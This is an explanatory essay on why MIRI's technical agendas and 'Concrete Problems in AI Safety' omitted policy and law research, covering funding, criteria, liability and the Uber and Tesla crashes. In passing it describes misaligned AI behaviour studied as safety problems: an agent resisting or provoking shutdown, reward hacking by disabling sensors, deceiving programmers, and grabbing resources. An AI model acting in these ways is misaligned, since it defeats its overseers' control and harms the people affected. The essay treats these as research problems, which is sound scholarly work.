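# Why MIRI's technical agendas and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out policy and law

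## What were these documents, and what would a section on policy have looked like?

AI safety is the branch of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Between December 2014 and July 2016, researchers in the field published three agendas, each a list of open problems that they hoped others would take up. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley wrote the other, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". All three list problems for mathematicians and computer scientists. None sets out research on policy or law, meaning the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI (many now call this subject AI governance).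 Another document, which began to circulate in January 2015 and which several of the same authors endorsed, did include such research, with separate headings for economics and for law and ethics.

### Three lists of technical problems

MIRI released its first agenda on 23 December 2014. Two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, wrote it under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*). They follow the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining a superintelligence as a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Since July 2016 the agenda has been titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). Its three questions are how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals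 formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its makers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda's problems fall under the first question and belong to logic and decision theory, such as how to reason about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out.

The third question leads to the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent earns points for doing a task, and its operators have a button that stops it. If the agent expects fewer points after a shutdown, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If the designers give it many points for shutting down, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button. The designers want the agent to stop when someone presses the button, but not to try to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein knew of one partial solution and found it unsatisfactory. They end with a "call to arms", a phrase they borrow from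 a 1994 appeal to computer scientists, which suggests they wanted computer scientists as readers.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out on 21 June 2016. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credits researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, with leading the work. Three of the six authors worked there: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They wrote for the machine learning community and wanted problems it could start experimenting on at once. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative.

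*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, roughly the unintended harm caused by badly designed systems. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each of five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers choose the wrong objective function, the formula used to score the system's performance, the robot may knock over a vase to clean faster (a negative side effect) or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The objective may also be right but impractical to check often. The robot cannot ask whether somebody still wants each stray object, so it has to learn from a few answers (scalable oversight). Even with a good objective, the robot can cause accidents because it has more to learn. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration) or carry habits from an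 office into a factory where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

MIRI announced its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, five weeks later, on 27 July 2016. Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote it while working at MIRI, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. The agenda describes eight research areas. It too is written for machine learning researchers, but it looks further ahead than "Concrete Problems", to systems much more capable than those of 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), three of the eight areas concern keeping a human involved in the system's decisions, for instance by training it to notice when its experience does not settle a question and to ask. The other five are meant to make a system safer when it acts on its own. One of these is mild optimization, which means getting a system to stop once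 it has achieved a goal pretty well, whereas an ordinary optimizer would keep using resources to make tiny improvements. MIRI planned to divide its research time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

### Alignment, and where policy begins

"Alignment", the word in MIRI's titles, generally means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. As an example of failure, Soares and Fallenstein describe a superintelligent system that is given the task of curing cancer and does so by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Such a system might understand that nobody wanted this, but they argue that its designers must also build it to act on that understanding.

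Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues *beneficial* goals. This is more demanding than what Taylor and her co-authors ask, which is how to align a system with the interests of its operators. A system that serves its operators faithfully may be very bad for everybody else. Soares and Fallenstein warn that total control over a superintelligence would put "unprecedented power into the hands of a small few", but then say that they largely leave the philosophical questions aside. A section on policy could have started with who may run such a system and who could stop them.

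Funders at the time already treated technical and policy research as separate funding options. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by GiveWell, a charity evaluator then looking into the field, lists technical research on the reliability of AI systems as one option for a philanthropist and research in law, ethics, economics and policy as another.

A single incident can raise both technical and policy questions. A Google photo application had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and the case was discussed in a conversation that Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Amodei treated it as a technical failure. He said the classifier had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and withheld a label. This is the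 fifth of the "Concrete Problems", and engineers can work on it with better data and statistics. Seth Baum, who worked on AI policy at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked who should be legally liable. The programmers had not intended the harm, so it would be odd to punish them as if they had, but they had released a kind of software that is bound to behave unpredictably. Engineers could not answer Baum's question by improving the classifier, nor would a liability rule show them how to make it detect unfamiliar inputs.

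### The 2015 priorities document

The best-known research agenda of the period included questions like Baum's. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is a reissue of a text that first accompanied an open letter in January 2015 and then appeared in *AI Magazine*. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. The paper's headings are as follows.

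| Part | Heading | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Optimizing AI's Economic Impact | Labour market forecasting; other market disruptions; policy for managing adverse effects; economic measures |
| Short-term | Law and Ethics Research | Liability and law for autonomous vehicles; machine ethics; autonomous weapons; privacy; professional ethics; general questions of public policy |
| Short-term | Computer Science Research for Robust AI | Verification; validity; security; control |
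| Long-term | Four separate headings | Verification; validity; security; control |

The legal questions are specific enough for a researcher to start work on. Russell and colleagues note that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits, and ask what legal framework would best secure the gain in safety. They ask whether existing "cyberlaw" should cover AI or whether AI needs its own law. On autonomous weapons, they ask whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, and whether states could enforce one. They also ask how to judge policies in general, and suggest some criteria: whether others can verify compliance, whether the policy reduces risk, whether it avoids stifling useful technology, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change.

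A research agenda on AI safety could therefore include a section on policy, roughly like this one. But as the table shows, every heading on economics, law and ethics is in the short-term part. The long-term part is about systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. All four of its headings are technical, and the text under them cites MIRI's 2014 agenda. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about present-day machine learning, so the document offered a ready model for a policy section there. It offered MIRI much less, because a section on policy for superintelligence would have had to be largely new, although the general criteria for judging a policy might have carried over.

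The agendas' authors must have known about the open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January 2015, less than three weeks after MIRI released its first agenda. The founders of the Future of Life Institute and Russell initiated it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015). More than 8,000 people had signed by the time the priorities document reappeared in 2016. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), describes the research it recommends as necessarily interdisciplinary and lists economics and law first among the disciplines. Its prominent signatories include Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Steinhardt, so at least one author of each of the three technical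 agendas signed it. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, also signed, and Russell and his co-authors thank him for comments on the priorities document.

Thousands of people signed, and signing did not commit them to doing the work. Still, it is hard to believe that these five would have signed if they thought research on AI law and policy was worthless.

Funding covered a similarly broad range of subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million in grants for 37 teams, whose subjects included law, policy and economics as well as computer science. "Concrete Problems" acknowledges that one of the institute's 2015 grants supported Christiano. Both later agendas cite the priorities document. Amodei and colleagues note that it covers several topics besides accidents, and Taylor and colleagues refer readers to it for a more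 general overview that includes other disciplines.

### Authors who knew one another

The three agendas do not represent three independent decisions to leave policy out, because Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", had debated MIRI's plans with its leaders well before any of the agendas existed. On 27 October 2013 they and Holden Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss the institute's strategy (MIRI, 2014). Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, Steinhardt a graduate student in computer science there, and Karnofsky co-chief executive of GiveWell. In the transcript that MIRI published, Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, explains that the three of them often found themselves criticising MIRI's strategy without really knowing what the institute was doing or why.

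The contacts continued. Taylor and her co-authors thank Christiano, and to a lesser extent Amodei and Olah, for seeding many of the ideas in MIRI's 2016 agenda. "Concrete Problems" thanks Taylor, Dewey and Karnofsky for discussions. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) calls four of the paper's authors friends and technical advisors of the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker for which he was writing. In its newsletter (copied on the Future of Life Institute's website), MIRI welcomed the paper as "a very promising new AI safety research agenda".

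The later authors therefore knew what the earlier ones had chosen to cover, and either group could easily have picked up an argument for concentrating on technical work from the other, though this doesn't mean that they agreed.

### Six candidate reasons

Six explanations for the missing policy sections deserve a test against the evidence:

- Tractability: the authors chose problems on which they thought someone could make progress straight away.
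- Scope: they were writing about one class of problem, and passed no judgement on the others.
- Division of labour: other people and organisations were working on policy, or were better placed to.
- Credibility: a strictly technical paper would get a hearing from AI researchers who had little patience with talk of superintelligence.
- Prematurity: it was too early to know what rules to write.
- Futility without technical solutions: a law cannot usefully require developers to build safe systems if nobody knows how to build one.

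Several of these explanations could be true together, but some explain more than others. Scope explains the least, because saying that a paper is about accidents tells the reader what it leaves out but not why it was limited that way.

The six explanations also differ in the kind of support they can have. A reason may be stated by an author, in writing or in speech, or inferred by somebody else from what the authors did or from their circumstances. For example, an author might have written that policy lay outside their competence, or a reader might conclude this from a list of authors who all work in computing. Stated reasons are not always the real or only ones, and an inference may well be correct. But an inference needs some fact that would be different if it were false, and the authors' employers and training would be much the same under nearly all six explanations. A reason that an author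 first gave years later is also weaker evidence of what they were thinking in 2014 or 2016 than one they gave at the time.

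## What reasons do MIRI's agendas give for their choice of problems?

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) say they mainly looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to leave to machines. The December 2014 version gives these four criteria in its closing discussion, and the revised version moves them to the introduction with little change in substance. If any of the four rules out policy research, the agenda indirectly gives a reason for leaving it out.

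### The four criteria

A problem is *tractable* if it is concrete and researchers can make progress on it immediately. Most of the work of aligning a superintelligent system is not yet tractable, because nobody has a design for such a system. Soares and Fallenstein therefore look for problems that almost any advanced system would raise, whether it arrives in ten years or a hundred. They compare this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine a player's next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by following the tree of possible moves and working backwards. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify trusting any shortcut.

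A topic is *uncrowded* if few people are already studying it and ordinary AI research may not solve it. The agenda's example of a crowded topic is program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but leave it out primarily because a "vibrant community" is already working on it. So a topic could be missing from the agenda even though they thought it was very important.

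*Focused* research helps people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. Far more effort was going into making AI capable than into aligning it, and the authors feared that somebody would build powerful systems long before anyone had the tools to use them safely. They apply this criterion fairly loosely. They admit that their work on logic and decision theory may look like general AI theory to some people, and that it could make intelligent systems of any kind easier to design, but they argue that it would help especially with aligned ones. In 2014 they wrote that it would make these "drastically easier" to design, and in the revision they changed this to "markedly easier".

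The criterion about *delegation* rests on the expectation that AI systems will eventually do much of the research themselves, so people should concentrate on the work they cannot safely hand over. For example, an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design the methods that remove such incentives. Most agents would have reason to do computer vision research well, however, because they would want to see better whatever their goals were.

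Program verification is the only field whose omission the authors explain. Neither version contains a similar sentence about law, policy or international agreements.

### Would a policy question have passed?

Suppose two companies are each close to building a superintelligent system. Each would like another six months of testing but fears that its rival will use those months to finish first. Each may then do better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither skipped them. A researcher could ask what agreement would make both willing to wait, and how each could check that the other was keeping to it.

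Tractability is the hardest criterion to judge here. Researchers could have made progress on an abstract version of the problem, because the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The agenda cites a result in which some programs that can read each other's source code cooperate in a single round of that game without letting other programs exploit them. Companies cannot inspect each other's intentions in this way, so the result does not solve the problem, but the agenda's mathematics was already quite close to it.

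A practical answer would have depended on facts that nobody had. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares, MIRI's new executive director, listed uncertainties he thought were strategically important, including how far ahead the leading developer would be and whether there would be an arms race. But MIRI didn't have a design for a superintelligent system either, so it studied what nearly all such systems would have in common. A policy researcher could have done something similar, since nearly any pair of close rivals would face some temptation to cut corners.

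The question easily counts as uncrowded. A participant in the same session asked which tasks in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) nobody was working on but somebody should be. Soares answered "Policy work / international coordination." He explained that people also have to make sure that somebody builds an aligned AI, which would be much harder during an international arms race. He evidently thought the problem needed more work even though many scholars already studied arms control and regulation, just as many computer scientists studied program verification.

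Read strictly, the definition excludes the question from being focused, because the criterion requires tools that are useful in designing aligned systems, and an agreement between two companies is not a design tool. But the agreement would serve the criterion's purpose well, because it would give alignment research time to catch up without helping anybody build a more capable system, as a better decision theory might.

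The question probably also passes the test about delegation. Developers face the temptation to cut corners while they are building the system, so they cannot leave it for the finished system to handle. Earlier and weaker AI systems might help draft or monitor an agreement, but there would be less reason to trust them if their makers had already cut corners.

### The word "technical"

On a fairly generous reading, the four criteria would therefore have admitted at least an abstract version of this question. But MIRI probably never tested such a question against them. It called the document a technical research agenda and presented the criteria as a way of choosing topics for a technical agenda. The Effective Altruism Forum notice announcing it, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, describes the intended readers as mostly technical people, including AI scientists.

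In July 2015, Soares described the order of the steps in a post called *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI 2015). The first step was to make two "specializing assumptions". MIRI would concentrate on AI that people write as new software, rather than computer emulations of human brains, and it would "specialize almost entirely in technical research". Its researchers then looked for problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. They applied their filters only after that. The three filters were now tractable, uncrowded and critical (the new name for the criterion about delegation).

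The definition of "tractable" had also narrowed. It now meant that MIRI could do productive *mathematical* research on the problem, which would include a game-theoretic model of the two companies but not most work on law or treaties.

Asking what would still be hard if the challenge were simpler also tends to exclude policy problems. MIRI's example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, even with that much computing power, which suggests that the theory lacks something basic. The race between developers can be simplified in the same way, to two companies that can see everything the other does and can enforce a contract. Most of the difficulty then disappears, because such agreements are hard largely due to secrecy, weak enforcement and the number of parties. This method can therefore make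 a problem look uninteresting even when it is very hard in practice.

MIRI supports its assumption about software by arguing that somebody would probably work out the brain's algorithms and use them in a program before anybody managed a complete emulation. It offers much less support for specialising in technical research. It says that the challenge is too large for one organisation, and it had only three people on its research team. It also says that it chose its researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, "rather than forecasting expertise or political acumen". But hiring mathematicians is part of specialising in mathematics, so it does not explain why MIRI specialised.

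The post at least makes clear that MIRI's choice of problems was not a judgement about importance. It says that knowing how to build the right system is useless if nobody builds it. It also describes AI as a global coordination problem in which developers have short-term incentives to cut corners, and says that solving this problem is important but is not MIRI's focus.

The 2014 agenda labels fourteen open problems "Technical problem", but it also includes one labelled "Philosophical problem", which is how to act when uncertain about what is morally right. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that questions of this kind are still largely philosophy, yet they give them a paragraph and some further reading, so they could have done the same for a policy problem.

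### Governance problems in the 2014 agenda

They had material for one, since the first version touches on governance in three places.

Soares and Fallenstein argue for focused research partly because people may learn to build superintelligent systems before they learn to align them. In that case, they warn, "teams have incentives to cut corners or take risks". They refer to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and conclude that researchers should work on alignment in particular, but do not ask how anyone might change the incentives.

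This sentence is missing from the revision, where Soares and Fallenstein write only of a "risky situation" in which powerful systems exist long before the tools for using them safely. They don't say why they cut the remark about teams. The cut may not mean much, because they were rearranging the whole discussion at the time, and Soares made the same point more strongly in a July 2015 post.

The 2014 agenda also warns about operators with total control over a superintelligent system, a position it calls a "moral hazard of extraordinary proportions", and the revision keeps this warning. The agenda recommends designing the system to serve other people's interests as well as its operators' wishes. The 2014 version suggests the interests of all humanity, or perhaps of all sentient life, while the revision refers to "others' common interest". The agenda adds that the designers will take on an unprecedented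 responsibility. But the designers might be taking instructions from the very operators who would gain most from a system that served only themselves, and the agenda doesn't discuss who could overrule those operators.

The third passage closes both versions. In a 1994 paper, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein have the opposite worry and ask, "what if society fails to reject systems that are unsafe?" A policy researcher would want to know who would reject them (a regulator, a court, the customers) and on what evidence. Soares and Fallenstein instead ask what would happen if somebody wrongly believed that a system was aligned, and they call for more alignment research.

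Each time, MIRI's agendas use a problem about how people and institutions behave as an argument for technical work. This is partly fair, because a regulator who wanted to reject unsafe systems would need a way to recognise them, and better theory could provide one. But the regulator would also need the power to reject them, which doesn't come from theory.

### "Difficult to purchase"

MIRI came closest to giving a reason for doing little work on policy in April 2013, twenty months before the agenda, when it explained why it was shifting its research towards mathematics (MIRI 2013). It had made that decision after dozens of hours of planning and with advice from more than twenty outsiders. The shift meant giving lower priority to what MIRI called strategic research, on how technologies will develop and which interventions would help. This covers policy along with much else, such as forecasting.

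MIRI did not think poorly of such research. It expected more of it to have high value if the quality was high. One member of staff, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had given it most of the first three months of the year. But it would get a minority of the research budget, and the first reason on MIRI's list was that good strategic research is "difficult to purchase". Very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute. Others found it hard to catch up, because the people who had done the thinking had mostly not written it up clearly. (MIRI also cited its comparative advantage in technical work and the greater interest that academics would take in mathematics.)

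Mathematical research was easier to fund, which is also why MIRI put it ahead of philosophy. MIRI expected a workshop for four to eight people to cost only about $5,000, so it could try out different people and formats cheaply before it hired anybody. The first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants and produced a new probabilistic logic.

This is an argument about tractability, but it concerns the supply of researchers, not whether the questions had answers. It also explains MIRI's spending better than its agenda, because MIRI would have needed to pay somebody to do strategic research but could have listed a few policy problems for other people at almost no cost. If newcomers could not catch up because so little was in writing, such a list might even have helped. MIRI planned one for mathematics, with Yudkowsky writing up open problems so that mathematicians could see what there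 was to do, and it hoped that Bostrom's forthcoming book would do something similar for strategy. The book came out before the agenda did, so the obstacle was probably somewhat smaller by December 2014, although one book could not have produced many qualified people in a few months.

Two years later, somebody on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Soares how he knew that MIRI's research would not be irrelevant or even harmful. He replied that he could see only two kinds of path to a good outcome. One was to build an aligned AI from scratch, and the other was a very large amount of global coordination, which would let humanity proceed slowly or reach brain emulation first. Both looked hard to him. He found building an aligned AI "slightly more promising", but strongly supported any attempt to make coordination more likely. He also said that as executive director he would think much more about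 global coordination than he had as a researcher.

A slight advantage may be a good reason for a team of three to choose mathematics, but it is a much weaker reason to leave policy out of a document that invites others to join in. Soares never gave it as a reason for the omission.

### The 2016 agenda

Taylor and colleagues organise MIRI's second agenda around the question of which design principles would best keep increasingly intelligent and autonomous learning systems aligned with their operators' interests. They concentrate on two technical obstacles: specifying the right objective function, and designing systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective function is slightly wrong. They say they aim to highlight topics *in machine learning* that "appear tractable today", so here too they choose the discipline before they test for tractability. They do not repeat the other three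 criteria from 2014. Their eight areas are as follows.

| Area | What researchers would try to achieve | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | The system notices when its training data leave a question open, and asks | All the Soviet tanks in the training pictures stand in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the system learns to detect brightness |
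| Robust human imitation | The system does a difficult task as a trusted person would | To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, the system may need a detailed psychological model of the engineer |
| Informed oversight | The system helps its overseer to judge its work | A system writes a novel, and the overseer cannot easily tell whether it is plagiarised |
| Generalizable environmental goals | The system pursues a real state of affairs, not a sensor reading | A system that should bring a sandwich holds a picture of one up to the camera |
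| Conservative concepts | The system avoids strange borderline cases | A system that should make screwdrivers makes extremely tiny ones |
| Impact measures | The system avoids large side effects | A system builds a house with materials stripped from the neighbours' houses |
| Mild optimization | The system stops when the result is good enough | A system that should make 1,000 paperclips uses every available resource to make sure of the number |
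| Averting instrumental incentives | The system has no default incentive to deceive people or compete for resources | A system wrongly concludes that people value only the sensation of pleasure, and gathers resources to put them on opiates |

The eight areas in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" are all technical, which fits its question about design principles. The main text uses the word "policy" only in its machine learning sense, a rule by which a system chooses its actions. The authors say that their list is not exhaustive, and they expect alignment to need machine learning scientists together with "specialists in a number of other disciplines". They don't name the disciplines or explain why their agenda leaves them out.

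Taylor and her co-authors do not explicitly raise any of the three governance problems from December 2014, but they come close to the one about cutting corners. Citing Christiano, they warn that if alignment techniques fail to keep up as systems grow more intelligent, large gaps will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. Such a gap would tempt a developer with a close rival to skip safety work. They reject solutions that would take too many resources in practice, and hope to keep the gap small by making safe methods more efficient and capable. They do not discuss how rules or agreements might address any gap that remained.

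## How does Concrete Problems set policy aside?

Unlike MIRI's agendas, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions policy research twice. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but that they will discuss another class of problem, accidents. Near the end they list six related problems, with one question and a few citations for each: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They say a thorough overview is beyond the paper's scope, but that research on these topics has "both urgency and great promise" and will probably overlap fruitfully with their own.

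Concrete Problems gives scope as its only reason for leaving policy out, and it doesn't explain why it drew the line where it did. The list of excluded topics offers some evidence, because it includes research by the paper's own coauthors. Two of the four works cited under transparency are by Olah, and one of those under security is by Steinhardt, so being on the list was clearly no sign of low regard. The other five topics on the list are mostly technical, so policy's exclusion can be explained without assuming any special objection to it.

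### What "policy" means in the paper

The policy item is about how to "predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of ML" (machine learning). Three of its four citations are about work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age* covers work and prosperity, Frey and Osborne ask how susceptible jobs are to computerisation, and Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn study the risk of automation to jobs in OECD countries.

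The fourth, *Open Robotics* (Calo, 2011), is a law article arguing that household robots will improve faster if they are "open", meaning that anyone can write software for them and owners can adapt them to new tasks. Calo fears that lawsuits will scare investors away from such robots. American courts have mostly protected software companies when a word processor freezes and a student loses a term paper, but they don't extend that protection to physical injuries, which robots can cause. Calo proposes that Congress shield the makers of open robots from lawsuits over what owners do with them, much as it shields gun manufacturers. He also suggests insuring individual robots, with premiums based on how much harm each could do.

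Liability comes into "Concrete Problems" only through a citation, and the article cited is mainly about the risk that too much liability would hold back an industry. Neither the item nor its citations deal with international agreements or licences for developers. The list comes closest to an agreement between states under "abuse", where the paper cites a 2015 open letter that called for a ban on some autonomous weapons. But abuse here means using an AI system to attack people, which is not an accident.

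The policy work that Amodei and colleagues say they support seems to be mostly about jobs, although their one-line item cites four references without defining "social consequences," which could cover almost anything. They neither endorse nor reject research on rules that would prevent *accidents*. Such research fits neither their sections on accidents, which are about design, nor their policy item, which is about the economy.

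### An accident as a designer's mistake

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets policy aside partly through its definition of an accident. It defines accidents as unintended harm that arises because "we" specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make other implementation errors. "We" presumably means people who build machine learning systems, so a question about accidents belongs in the paper if the answer would change how they build them.

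"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" responds to the objection that a bad objective function is just an individual designer's incompetence, and so not a topic for research. It argues that such mistakes have general causes. For example, any robot has to judge its work through imperfect sensors, which is why the cleaning robot can gain by switching off its vision. If many designers face the same problem, it's worth looking for a general solution.

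This is a good argument, but it applies equally well to causes outside engineering. Many designers may make the same mistake because they share a deadline, or because none of them pays for the damage. The paper comes close to this point when it calls avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. An economist would usually think of taxes, liability or regulation. Amodei and colleagues instead suggest designing agents that understand the interests of the people around them.

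The definition also does not clearly cover harm that somebody foresaw. In a broader version, "Concrete Problems" describes an accident as a case where the system's results were "harmful and unexpected". Suppose a company knows that one in ten thousand of its cleaning robots will catch fire, and sells them anyway because a redesign would be expensive. The fires are not unexpected, at least to the company, and they are not abuse either, since nobody is using the robots to attack anyone. An engineer could still work on the wiring, but the decision to sell was not an engineering error.

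David Krueger, an AI researcher who gave detailed feedback on a draft of "Concrete Problems", later objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse for much the same reason. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that "accident" makes an obvious risk that developers neglected sound unpredictable. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah seems right about the word, and Krueger conceded that this was a good point. But the narrowing in "Concrete Problems" comes from its definition of "accident", and would remain if the paper had used another word. Krueger thought the distinction was probably a useful simplification in that paper.

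### "Ready for experimentation today"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls its problems "ready for experimentation today" and suggests experiments for all five. A student with a computer could have started on some of them straight away. In one of these, an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, whose positions change each time, and the researcher checks whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. In another, an agent learns to balance a pole while seeing its reward in only 10% of episodes.

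Nobody can try out a liability rule like this. A researcher could compare accident rates in places with different rules, but in 2016 there were few autonomous robots and few rules to compare. *Conversation with Dario Amodei (2017)*, a blogger's summary of a talk a year after the paper, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems and can proceed like any other machine learning research. Liability research could easily have helped with present-day problems, but it would not have proceeded like machine learning research.

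The experimental test also excluded technical work. Amodei and colleagues praise engineers who formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but note that such proofs are often infeasible for modern machine learning. They describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and not much focused on modern systems. Privacy and security are missing because the paper is about accidents; researchers were already running plenty of experiments on both. Most policy research was neither experimental nor about accidents, so relaxing one requirement would probably not have brought it in.

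### One injured cat, two questions

The office-cleaning robot example shows what this leaves out. Amodei and colleagues imagine the robot meeting a pet for the first time and trying to wash it with soap. Calo has a similar example, in which a Roomba robotic vacuum cleaner runs over an animal's tail. Suppose that a robot injures the office cat.

"Concrete Problems" treats this kind of failure as distributional shift. The robot should have noticed that the cat was unfamiliar, then stopped or asked a person. Engineers could test a solution by putting unfamiliar objects in the robot's way and counting how often it notices that they are unfamiliar.

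A lawyer would ask who is liable for the vet's bill. Calo thinks the answer is fairly simple if the robot has one job and runs only its maker's software. The maker can anticipate what might go wrong, so it may be liable if the design causes an injury in normal use. If the owner has reprogrammed the robot, the owner is arguably responsible. The question is much harder for an open robot running a third party's cleaning program. A court would have to find out whether the fault was in the hardware, the operating system or the program, and the maker could not easily blame misuse, because the robot has no set use.

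The answer to either question affects the other. A maker who has to pay for injured cats has a reason to fund a better detector. Calo notes that even where a claim requires fault, a defendant need only have foreseen the general type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Once researchers have published a warning that robots misjudge unfamiliar things, a maker would probably find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Amodei and colleagues predicted this kind of overlap but do not discuss any examples involving law.

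### Three of the problems in practice

In their short workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" with real cases. They wrote it at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI.

Raji and Dobbe use two fatal car crashes as their cases for safe exploration. Carmakers improve their software with data from public roads, so other road users bear part of the risk while the system is learning. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's managers could review the behavior of the people behind the wheel but rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, federal investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

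This overstates the finding. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone. It treated Uber's safety culture as the source of several contributing factors, such as the company's poor oversight of its operators. The NTSB also faulted the pedestrian for crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of testing.

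The technology also failed. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's design did not let the car brake hard to lessen the force of a collision. It relied on the operator, who looked up about one second before the car hit. "Concrete Problems" partly anticipates this in its section on safe exploration, where it warns that a system may act too fast for a human overseer to judge.

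The approach in *Concrete Problems* doesn't explain why Uber accepted such a design. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, argue that thinking in terms of accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm, and to whether an engineer was patient, competent or cautious enough. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote before the NTSB reached its conclusions, and they give too little weight to the car's failure to classify the woman, but their point about pressure doesn't depend on that.

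Most of the NTSB's recommendations after the crash were about policy. It wanted Arizona to make developers apply for a permit to test and submit a plan for handling inattentive operators. Experts would evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. This is licensing, which the policy item in "Concrete Problems" does not mention.

The other crash killed the driver of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Raji and Dobbe emphasise that he could have overridden the car's Autopilot system but had come to rely on it too much. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* supports this, though it also blames a truck driver who failed to yield. It adds that Autopilot's design let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods. The crash happened six weeks before "Concrete Problems" came out, but the federal defect investigation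 that brought it to the NTSB's notice began a week after publication, so the paper could hardly have used it.

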